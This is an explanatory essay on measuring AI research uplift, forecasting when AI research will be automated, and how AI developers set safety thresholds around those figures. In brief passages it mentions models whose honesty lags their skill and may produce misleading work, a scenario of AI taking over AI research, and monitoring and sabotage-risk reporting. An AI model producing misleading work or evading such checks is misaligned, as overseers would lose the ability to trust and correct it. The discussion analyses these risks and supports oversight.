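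Small differences in judgment may matter more over a whole project, where one poor choice can waste all the work that follows. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026), agents handled all the engineering on two projects, but the original researchers rejected both results. If engineering took 80% of the time on such a project, Amdahl's law would give a 5x uplift to a team that used these agents for the engineering and did the rest itself, but a company that relied on the agents alone would have had no acceptable paper.

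Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. The original authors may also have preferred their own approach. Human researchers have papers rejected too. In a fairer test, reviewers would judge papers by agents and by people without knowing which were which.

### Faster progress with people still involved

A recent outside assessment suggests that assistance alone can speed up a company considerably. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3x to 3x). METR attributed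 around 80% of the acceleration to AI but was very uncertain about that share.

Staff told METR that research advanced mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though METR thought the pace could increase further.

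These findings are hard to reconcile with METR's own forecasting formula. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it makes overall progress 1.8x as fast. Under Greenblatt's conversion, that would require a serial labor acceleration of about 4.2x, which the formula converts to 76% of the work being automated. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, which the formula converts to 92%. METR considers such polls very weak evidence, but even an accurate 12x would not show that AI could do 92% of the work alone.

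The assessment also found signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. If they do, uplift might at first change very little. Suppose an employee now spends six minutes supervising a task that used to take an hour, and a more reliable model makes those six minutes unnecessary. If this happened for a tenth of the company's tasks, and the rest still took half their original time, uplift would rise only from 2.17x to 2.22x, while the share of tasks needing no human time would rise from zero to 10%.

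## Extending the trend to more capable systems

Even if the imaginary company has measured its uplift correctly and knows how much of the work AI has taken over, it cannot forecast when AI research will be automated without a rule for how the uplift will grow. The simplest approach is to plot uplift over time and extend the line. The alternative is to plot uplift against a measure of AI capability and forecast capability separately.

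### Uplift against the calendar

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a calendar method in August 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use it to forecast the arrival of an "automated coder". They define this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They assume that coding uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate:

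$$U(t) = 1 + (U_0 - 1)\,2^{t/d}$$

U₀ is today's uplift, t is the number of months from now, and d is the gain's doubling time in months. Subtracting one from the uplift gives the gain, because an uplift of 1x means no gain. If the gain keeps doubling, an uplift of 1.5x becomes 2x, then 3x, then 5x.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20x for an automated coder. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. The 20x target is uncertain, but raising it to 32x, the figure the AI Futures Project's full model gives in the median case, would add less than four months.

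The starting value matters more. If a company overestimates its gain by a factor of two, its forecast is one doubling time too early, whatever the target. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, the lower of the two results from METR's second trial, as something like a lower bound on today's uplift. Starting from 1.04x instead of 2x would add 23 months to the forecast.

The same rule can apply to serial labor acceleration, which covers all of a company's work, not only its coding. The table shows how long it would take to reach 5.3x, at which overall AI progress doubles under Greenblatt's conversion.

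| Serial labor acceleration today | Gain doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 11 months | 15.5 months | 31 months |
| 2.5x | 5.3 months | 7.6 months | 15 months |
| 4x | 1.8 months | 2.6 months | 5.2 months |

These starting values are close to Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic in April, Kwa's estimate from code output in July, and Anthropic's staff poll in March. At Kokotajlo's doubling time, using the lowest value instead of the highest changes the date by about a year.

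### Evidence for the five-month doubling

The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys of its own staff. In a survey about Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, a group of heavy Claude Code users reported a median uplift of 1.25x. The poll on Mythos Preview about seven months later gave 4x. The gain, meaning the uplift minus 1, had grown twelvefold from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend for Anthropic's models. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for Greenblatt and his own colleague Eli Lifland, who both thought growth was slower.

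The two surveys had different groups of respondents and different methods of averaging their answers. METR concluded that another of these surveys, which Anthropic cited in its February risk report, provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

The AI Futures Project accepts that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this would not affect the doubling time unless the bias had grown. This is right if employees exaggerate the gain (uplift minus 1) by a constant factor. For example, if they always report twice the true gain, it rose from 0.125 to 1.5, which is still twelvefold. But if they report 1.2 times their true uplift, the true values were 1.04x and 3.33x, so the gain grew 56-fold and doubled every five weeks. If they overestimated their uplift by half, as the developers in METR's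 first trial did, AI was slowing them down in September 2025 and no doubling time can be calculated. The bias affects the result this much because the series starts so close to 1x, which makes it a poor basis for measuring growth.

The poll results have kept rising since then. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff reported an average of about 12x, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. The reported gain (the multiplier minus one) therefore rose from 3 in March to 11 in October, doubling every 3.7 months. Under Greenblatt's conversion, the serial labor acceleration of 4x reported in March would make overall progress 1.75 times as fast, and 12x would make it about three times as fast. But METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had only doubled in speed, for all reasons together. The employees may be exaggerating more than they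 did in the spring, an exception the AI Futures Project allowed for.

People outside the AI companies expect slower growth. The median respondent in METR's survey of technical workers put value uplift at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027. The gain above 1x rises from 0.3 to 1 and then to 1.5, which implies a doubling time of about 7 months in the first year and about 20 months in the second. Starting from 2x in March 2026, uplift would reach 5.3x by January 2027 at Kokotajlo's rate and in October 2029 at the rate the respondents predicted.

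The respondents may have assumed linear growth. Their estimates rose by 0.7 for the past year and 0.5 for the next, and people often extend growth this way even when it compounds. They also gave their 2025 figure from memory, although METR notes that it agrees with what people told researchers at the time.

Part of the difference comes from what each group estimated. METR asked about the value of all of a person's work, which grows more slowly than coding speed because other tasks become the bottleneck. In the earlier example of an engineer who divides the day between documents and pull requests, a rise in coding speed from 5x to 20x increased the value of the day from 2.24x to 4.47x. If the gain in coding speed doubled every 5 months over that range, the gain in value would double about every 7.6 months.

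### Uplift against capability

A trend in uplift over time depends on how fast AI becomes more capable and how much extra uplift each improvement brings. Separating the two lets a forecaster revise one without the other. In August the AI Futures Project put the best model at 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and assumed growth of 15 points a year. At that rate, a 5-month doubling time means the gain doubles every 6.25 points, and an uplift of 20x corresponds to an index of about 188. Reaching 188 would take 21 months at that rate, 32 months if capability grew by 10 points a year, and 11 months if it grew by 30.

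The AI Futures Project applies the same reasoning to revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, so the forecasters guess how much revenue an automated coder would bring in and extend the trend to that level. Extrapolating from uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates for an automated coder. The forecasters found this somewhat encouraging but said they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

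Both relations still rest on surveys and judgment. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), by the economist Ali Merali, measured the effect of better models in an experiment. In it, 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks using language models trained with different amounts of computing power. For each tenfold increase in that computing power, the translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. The models are now obsolete, and translation has little in common with AI research.

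In a later study, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, Merali had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do professional tasks using one of 13 models. Each year of progress in the models cut working time by 8%. Merali attributed 56% of the improvement to more computing power and 44% to better algorithms. The gains were larger for analysis than for work in which the AI had to use tools over several steps.

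Because people used old and new models during the same experiment, Merali could separate the effect of a better model from the effect of more practice, an advantage over surveys of a company's staff. Merali's trend is also far slower than Kokotajlo's. If working time falls by 8% a year, an uplift of 1.5x would take about 15 years to become 5.3x, rather than 15.5 months.

The slower figure is not a good forecast for AI research either. The tasks in the experiment were short and already specified, and the study predates the coding agents of 2026. A worker who reads and edits a chatbot's answer can save only so much time, however good the answer is. Handing a whole project to an agent changes how much of a person's time the project takes, and a line fitted to earlier models cannot predict when agents will be able to do whole projects. An AI company could repeat the experiment by randomly assigning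 its engineers to use models released six months apart.

### Time horizons as a rival basis

The AI Futures Project originally forecast when an automated coder would arrive from time horizons alone. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The shorter doubling time and other changes, such as results from newer models, moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

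The trend in time horizons has no obvious end point, because nobody knows whether an automated coder needs to complete tasks that take a person a month, a year or longer. The AI Futures Project doubts that any finite length is enough. At a doubling time of 4 months, raising the requirement from a month to a year would make the forecast date 14 months later. The forecasters also disagree about how sharply the growth of horizons will accelerate as models improve, which can change the date by many years. In the LessWrong discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one participant wrote that a solid trend in coding uplift would be "significantly better than the METR trend".

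A model's horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by Greenblatt, estimates that horizons are around 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks. On randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies, he thinks they are two or three times shorter than on METR's. A model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then have a 320-hour horizon on the easily checked tasks and a five- to eight-hour horizon on the companies' internal tasks. If horizons double every 4 months, using one of these two kinds of task instead of the other shifts a forecast by about two years.

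Even short-term forecasts of METR's time-horizon series have failed. Early in 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. That spring, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but could not say how much longer it was. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks, so forecasters lack good data for the models that matter most to them.

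The AI Futures Project now gives uplift more weight than time horizons or revenue, but concedes that horizons are easier to measure. METR can run the same tasks on every new model. Nobody has a comparable series for uplift, and the available figures come mostly from staff polls.

### Wider use and practice

Uplift can grow while the AI stays the same. Employees learn which tasks to delegate, companies connect the tools to their systems, and people who had ignored the tools start to use them. If 30% of the imaginary company's engineers use AI and it doubles their productivity, the average gain is 30%. If use spreads to 90% of them, the gain triples to 90%. Without a better model, it can then rise only to 100%, so a forecast that extended the earlier growth would be far too high.

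Anthropic's 2025 staff study shows how large this effect might be. Over a year, the productivity gain that staff reported grew 2.5-fold, to 50%, while the share of their work done with Claude grew 2.1-fold, to 60%. The gain per percentage point of work done with Claude therefore grew by only 17%. If it had then stayed constant, the total gain could have reached at most 83%, with staff using Claude for all of their work.

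This calculation probably understates the contribution of better models, because people began to use Claude for more of their work when it became good enough to help. Staff have also since reported gains far above 83%, so wider use cannot explain most of the later rise in reported gains unless staff have also begun to exaggerate much more. Demirer and colleagues found that early users of Claude Code on GitHub gained sharply when a new model came out, which also supports better models as the explanation.

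If half of the recent doublings came from wider use and practice, the doubling time would lengthen from 5 months to 10 once those gains ran out. Reaching 5.3x from 2.5x would then take 15 months instead of 7.6. A company could measure the effect of practice by keeping a random group of employees on an old model for six months and tracking how much their uplift grew.

### The last tasks

Steady doubling also contains an assumption about the work AI cannot yet do. If AI does a share f of the old work and people do the rest at their usual speed, uplift is 1/(1−f), and the gain is

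$$U - 1 = \frac{f}{1-f}$$

Uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate if and only if the automated share, f, follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve toward 100%.

The curve could have a different ceiling. If a tenth of the work always needs a person, f approaches 90% and uplift cannot exceed 10x. The AI Futures Project's full model instead sets the ceiling above 100%, so that f reaches 100% in finite time. The forecasters chose this because they consider it unrealistic that people will always be better at some important coding tasks. The table compares three ceilings, all with a starting uplift of 2x and an initial doubling time of 5 months.

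| Ceiling of the curve | After 5 months | After 10 months | After 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.9x | 4.4x | 7.6x |
| 100% | 3.0x | 5.0x | 17x |
| 110% | 3.1x | 5.6x | All work automated |

After five months, the three forecasts differ by less than any existing study could detect. Even after ten months, a company that measured 5x with an error of 20% either way could not rule out any of them. By the time anyone could tell from the data which forecast was right, one of the three companies would be close to needing no human coders.

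Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures forecasters, describes how growth could slow before then. An AI's technical skill may improve much faster than its honesty and judgment. If a company needs all three before it can leave the AI unsupervised, checking for unreliable or misleading work would become the bottleneck. He adds that these problems have already reduced uplift, so the past trend partly includes their effect.

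People who expect a plateau need to specify which work will remain hard to automate. Coding once seemed to be such work because models could not handle large code bases, but it now has the strongest evidence of productivity gains. That progress does not show that AI will develop research judgment as quickly, particularly since AI improves fastest on tasks where a computer can check the result.

### Chips and new skills

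Extrapolating a trend by date assumes that companies will keep adding computing power as fast as they do now. Computing power accounts for 54% of the growth in time horizons, according to Tadepalli's figures. If the same were true of the Epoch Capabilities Index, computing power would contribute 8 of the 15 points the index gains each year. Halving the growth of computing power would then reduce the total to 11 points a year and lengthen a 5-month doubling time to almost 7 months. Kokotajlo's 21 months to an automated coder would become 29. The delay would be longer if fewer chips also meant fewer experiments and slower progress in algorithms.

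METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and found no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would impose major ones over the next 12 months. Infobae reports that METR was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate pause by companies or governments would make automation arrive later than forecast without proving the method wrong.

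Uplift could also grow faster than the trend predicts. Suppose the imaginary company's staff split their time evenly between coding and other research work, and AI has made only the coding four times as fast. Under the square-root rule used earlier, the uplift is 2x. If a new model then doubles the speed of the other research work, uplift jumps to 2.83x, as much growth as the old trend would bring in four months.

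Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research that would be a step in this direction. In these results, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste, the skill of judging which experiments are worth running, on tasks with verifiable answers. Real research questions rarely have answers that can be checked, so the result may not apply to them.

### Whether the pace is rising

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI is not on any of the steep paths that forecasters describe. In new data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, the companies' agents handle much shorter tasks than the forecasters' projections imply. The length of task that OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend predicted. Naam thinks benchmarks mislead because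 their designers favor tasks that a computer can grade, whereas real work is messier.

Naam gives strong evidence against using benchmark horizons to predict what agents can do on real projects. Greenblatt also finds that horizons are shorter inside companies than on benchmarks, but he saw no sign that the gap was growing rapidly, while Naam says it widens every month. Naam's evidence is weaker on whether progress is accelerating at all, since growth can fall short of a steep projection and still be faster than before. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured horizon. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because it has published less detail than OpenAI.

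METR's November assessment of Anthropic suggests the opposite. According to Infobae, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's results included models Anthropic had not released, and that these continued the faster growth. Outsiders who looked only at released models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend.

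However, the estimate is sensitive to how it is calculated. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which is Naam's complaint about benchmarks in general, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

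These choices matter for any forecast that starts from METR's result. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, a pace of 1.9x requires a serial labor acceleration of about 3.8x under Greenblatt's conversion, while a pace of 1.4x requires 2x. With a 5-month doubling time, the company would be three months from 5.3x if its pace is 1.9x and ten months away if its pace is 1.4x.

### Forecasts since October 2026

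METR's assessment has already changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take it to mean that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the group's most aggressive model forecast from August had given this less than a 4% chance by November.

The update concerns a "superhuman AI researcher", a more demanding milestone than the automated coder. It is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that this would happen before 2029. After comparing several methods, all the group's forecasters now expect it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development.

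| What Lifland and colleagues extend | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's work at each automation level | Late 2027 |
| The growing effect of each capability point on research uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Labor uplift reported by employees | Mid-2028 |
| The full model, keeping only simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7x by November 2026 | February 2027 |

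Extending the trend in the uplift that employees report gives the latest of the five dates. Lifland and colleagues think this date may be too late because the method leaves out how automation speeds up progress. They also think the employees' reports may be too optimistic, which could make the date too early.

Several of the methods rely on the same recent data from Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The February date also depends on keeping only simulations to which the model assigned a very low probability, which selects the model's most extreme settings. If those probabilities were low because the model's structure is wrong, the extreme settings are no better a guide than the others. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the error but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly and warned that the modeling might contain mistakes.

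Uplift estimates have changed greatly in a short time. The forecasters had earlier compared events with *AI 2027*, their scenario of AI taking over AI research. A passage quoted in the comments on the blog Second Thoughts put uplift at only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then, compared with 65% for all its measures together. By November the forecasters thought AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the scenario. The reversal is probably due as much to poor measurement as to a change in the technology. The forecasters had also lowered their estimate of uplift at the scenario's starting date, which made later growth look slow.

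Others have revised their views by less. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks that the shift toward earlier dates is correct, but that some people are overreacting and that much of the evidence had been available for months. He also points out that small differences in an accelerating trend can lead to very different dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who complains that METR's report "is missing too much" because Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence.

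In April, Greenblatt said that a true serial labor acceleration of 4x at Anthropic would cut his median time to an automated coder from 4 years to about 1.3. That is a larger cut than a steady trend would produce. Going from 1.55x to 20x in 4 years means that the gain above 1x doubles every 9.4 months, and at that rate a company starting from 4x would still need just over 2 years to reach 20x. In Redwood Research's post on the 4x figure, he explains that he would take a credible 4x mainly as evidence that current models were closer in capability to full automation than he had thought.

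METR's estimate nearly meets his condition, since the AI Futures Project's 1.7x corresponds to a serial labor acceleration of 3.7x under his conversion. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. But the condition applied to April. An uplift of 4x then would have been stronger evidence for a short timeline than an uplift close to 4x by October, after two further generations of models.

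## How developers and outside reviewers use the figures

AI companies use these measurements both to forecast and to decide what safety precautions to take. Several have published thresholds for AI research and said what they intend to do once a model crosses one. A company has to judge whether AI has sped up its research by a stated amount, using the same polls, tests and trends as forecasters.

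### Thresholds for AI research

In March 2025 Anthropic separated two of the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. One was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the other was the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration in effective training compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to early 2024. Two years of progress in one year would therefore be a 35²-fold increase, or roughly 1,000-fold.

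Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, also described AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean either doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, from April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant the pace of progress in aggregate AI capabilities.

The two readings set very different thresholds. Under Greenblatt's conversion, doubling researchers' productivity makes overall progress only 1.3x as fast, and doubling overall progress takes a productivity uplift of about 5.3x. Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of about 4x in March, which passes the threshold if it refers to researchers' productivity but not if it refers to overall progress. Anthropic said it made the change because of readers' comments and that the substance of the policy stayed much the same.

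OpenAI's thresholds are closer to measures of productivity. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for AI self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have helped in 2024. The "Critical" level is fully automated AI research. One sign would be that models improve by a full generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that this pace lasts for several months.

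Giving every researcher an assistant roughly doubles the workforce. In the earlier example, doubling the workforce had the same effect as making everyone 1.5 times faster, which would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2x. A company could therefore reach OpenAI's High level long before it reached Anthropic's doubling. Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic in April, 1.55x, would already have been about enough to reach OpenAI's High level.

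Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has one level for AI that has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. Another level is for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. The first level doesn't define "substantially" with a number, so the company has to decide what counts.

What a company does after crossing a threshold also varies. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes four measures that Anthropic plans to complete by the time its models reach the doubling threshold:

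- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- central logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for signs of trouble
- systematic assessments of Claude's behavior, including tests of the assessment methods themselves
- internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than the outside participants in its bug bounty program do

Mowshowitz thinks these would not be enough and that Anthropic is not close to completing all of them. Version 3.1 of the policy also states that Anthropic remains free to pause development when the policy does not require a pause.

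### The survey of 16 employees

Much of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) depends on one weak measurement. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It argued that the model could not yet do the job of an entry-level researcher, and so was far from automating all of the company's AI research.

Anthropic's automated tests no longer gave much support to this argument. Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set. On a second set it scored 0.613. A score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and thought, with low confidence, that progress had been fairly steady for about a year.

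Anthropic reported that none of the 16 technical staff it surveyed thought there was a more than 50% chance that better tooling could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Staff said that the model could not manage a week of ambiguous work on its own and lacked the organizational knowledge to set priorities.

METR reviewed this part of the report and agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report's evidence. It relied instead on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

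Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, which had not been made public. The most serious objection to the survey's design in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is that the lowest answer option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", was too broad. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance of the model replacing entry-level researchers within three months, they would all have chosen that answer. Anthropic could then still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold, although a 40% chance is not a very low risk. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

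Given its own trials, METR also doubted that employees can judge such questions accurately. It especially doubted that they could judge how good a model might become with better tooling after spending little time with it.

Two further objections are that the survey's wording and Anthropic's follow-up put pressure on employees to give a low answer. In the survey's title and opening line, Anthropic told employees that it would use the survey to decide whether the model needed the company's next level of safeguards. It put the main question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. After five of the 16 employees gave an answer other than "unlikely", Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. It said that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

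The five may well have misread the question. But Anthropic did not follow up in the same way with the other eleven, some of whom might have imagined a harder threshold than Anthropic intended. Correcting mistakes in only one direction pushes the result that way, even if every correction is right. METR rated the wording and the follow-up as minor issues. It saw no reason, from the summaries it received, to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

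Anthropic had counted one of the five as a "no", although this person never directly said that the model fell short. METR thought an accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, so it also wrote an updated review without the objection.

One reader of Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude Opus 4.5 also agreed with the company's conclusions about its thresholds, but would have been much less sure based on the card alone. In both cases, people outside Anthropic accepted the conclusion because of what they knew from other sources. This is harder to do when a company doesn't release its best model.

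### Acceleration without replacement

METR had a more basic objection, which would apply even to a perfect survey. Showing that AI cannot replace researchers does not show that it cannot greatly speed up research. METR described a company in which AI does all the engineering, runs all the experiments and analyzes the results, while people choose the overall direction. Such a company could make progress far faster than today, even without automating the whole job.

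Suppose staff at the imaginary company spend 90% of their time carrying out research and 10% choosing its direction. If AI does the first part without using any staff time, the uplift is 10x and, by Greenblatt's conversion, overall progress is 2.7 times as fast. That is well past Anthropic's doubling, yet employees could still truthfully say in a survey that the AI has poor judgment about priorities and cannot replace a colleague.

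A threshold based on replacement therefore misses part of the risk, which is a reason to measure the pace of progress as well. METR also objected that Anthropic had assumed, without argument, that AI research was an early proxy for other dangerous fields. METR thought the assumption was probably right but wanted evidence, such as a comparison of how far AI had automated each field.

### Whether the pace has doubled

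Measuring the pace directly also has problems, as happened with Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic tracked its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and compared the trend before and after a chosen model.

| Model at which the trend changes | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3x |

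The first ratio is just under 2, and the second is more than twice as large. The later starting point leaves only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so one unusually strong model determines the result. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the earlier trend line, while Claude Opus 4.7, released after it, was only about one point above. But Opus 4.7 was also the weaker model, so this does not show that progress at the frontier had returned to normal.

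Anthropic's threshold also requires that AI cause the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believed that AI had not caused the jump to Mythos Preview. This judgment matters more than the choice of trend line, since even a 4.3x acceleration would not cross the threshold if people caused it. It is also much harder for outsiders to check, because they would need to know which ideas improved the model and whether people or AI came up with them.

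By August, Anthropic was less confident that the risk from automated research was low. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company's second Risk Report said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says Anthropic still rated this risk "low", but with noticeably less conviction, because the best task-based tests had saturated. In February, Anthropic had used both "low" and "very low" for the same risk.

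The August report included a new test, CoBench, in which a model has to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose. It considers 85% the score at which a model might fully substitute for its research staff.

| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
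| "Model 2" (internal) | 62.8% |

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2. The model scored 12.5 percentage points higher than Mythos 5 on CoBench but only 1.5 points higher on the company's capabilities index, a lead that Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. Someone watching only the index would have seen little change, even though the model was noticeably better at Anthropic's own work. However, Mythos 5 scored below the older Mythos Preview on CoBench, so a gap of a few points on that test may mean little. CoBench also tests diagnosis, whereas a researcher must first decide which problems deserve attention.

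In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found the model comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research, not close to substituting for the company's research staff, and below the threshold for acceleration caused by AI.

That second finding is less secure because METR later thought that the mid-July models might plausibly have crossed the threshold. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration that METR estimated in October, its contribution is 1.8x, with a range of 1.24x to 2.6x that includes the threshold. METR also compared the present with 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic's policy refers to 2018–2024, so even a precise estimate would need converting.

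### How early the warning is

Anthropic wrote in August that the doubling "functions as a potential early warning". It most fears a self-reinforcing acceleration that multiplies effective compute by between a thousand and ten billion within a year. If the earlier rate of 35x a year is still the baseline, the bottom of that range equals about two years of progress in one, which is the same as the doubling, and the top equals about six and a half. The warning would therefore come well before the worst cases, but only as the mildest was already happening.

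The warning could also come late, depending on how the company measures. If the imaginary company's pace doubled overnight and it compared the latest twelve months of progress with the old rate, the result would be 1.25x after three months, 1.5x after six, and 2x only after a full year. A shorter period would give an earlier warning, but a single strong model could then trigger it, as the 4.3x figure for Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic's 2025 wording allowed for the delay by counting projected as well as observed acceleration, although a projection is easier to dispute.

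### Reasons to report high or low

A company has reasons to push the figures in both directions. Reporting a large productivity gain helps it sell coding tools, attract investors and recruit. But crossing a threshold brings expensive precautions, possible delays and attention from regulators, which gives the company a reason to keep its estimate of acceleration low.

These two aims conflict less than one might expect, because a company can publish a high uplift and still conclude that its overall progress has not doubled. Anthropic, for example, published the 4x figure but not how it estimates the uplift needed to double progress, so outsiders cannot calculate how close the company is to its threshold.

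Incentives can affect the result even when everyone is honest. Suppose progress at the imaginary company is 2.4 times as fast as before. If its managers attribute 60% of the acceleration to AI, AI's contribution is 1.84x, which is less than a doubling. If they attribute 80% to AI, it is 2.12x, which is more than a doubling. Both shares are defensible, but the managers know that the higher one would be more burdensome for the company.

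A company can also change the threshold. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless, Anthropic or another leading company would revise the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects these companies to be cautious with a model that is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He would prefer that they keep their original commitments even when doing so has drawbacks, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why a threshold should not count.

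However, Mowshowitz, who was initially skeptical of Anthropic's risk reports, now thinks they contain a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. Anthropic did not have to reveal Model 2, for instance. It also said in February 2026 that ruling out the possibility that a model had crossed its entry-level threshold had come to depend on more subjective judgments than it would like. It had therefore already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Such a rule is less exposed to bias because the precaution no longer depends on a doubtful measurement.

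### Figures that companies could publish

Some proposed measures would rely less on judgment. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, suggests tracking how researchers use their time and what share of research spending goes to capital, such as chips, rather than labor.

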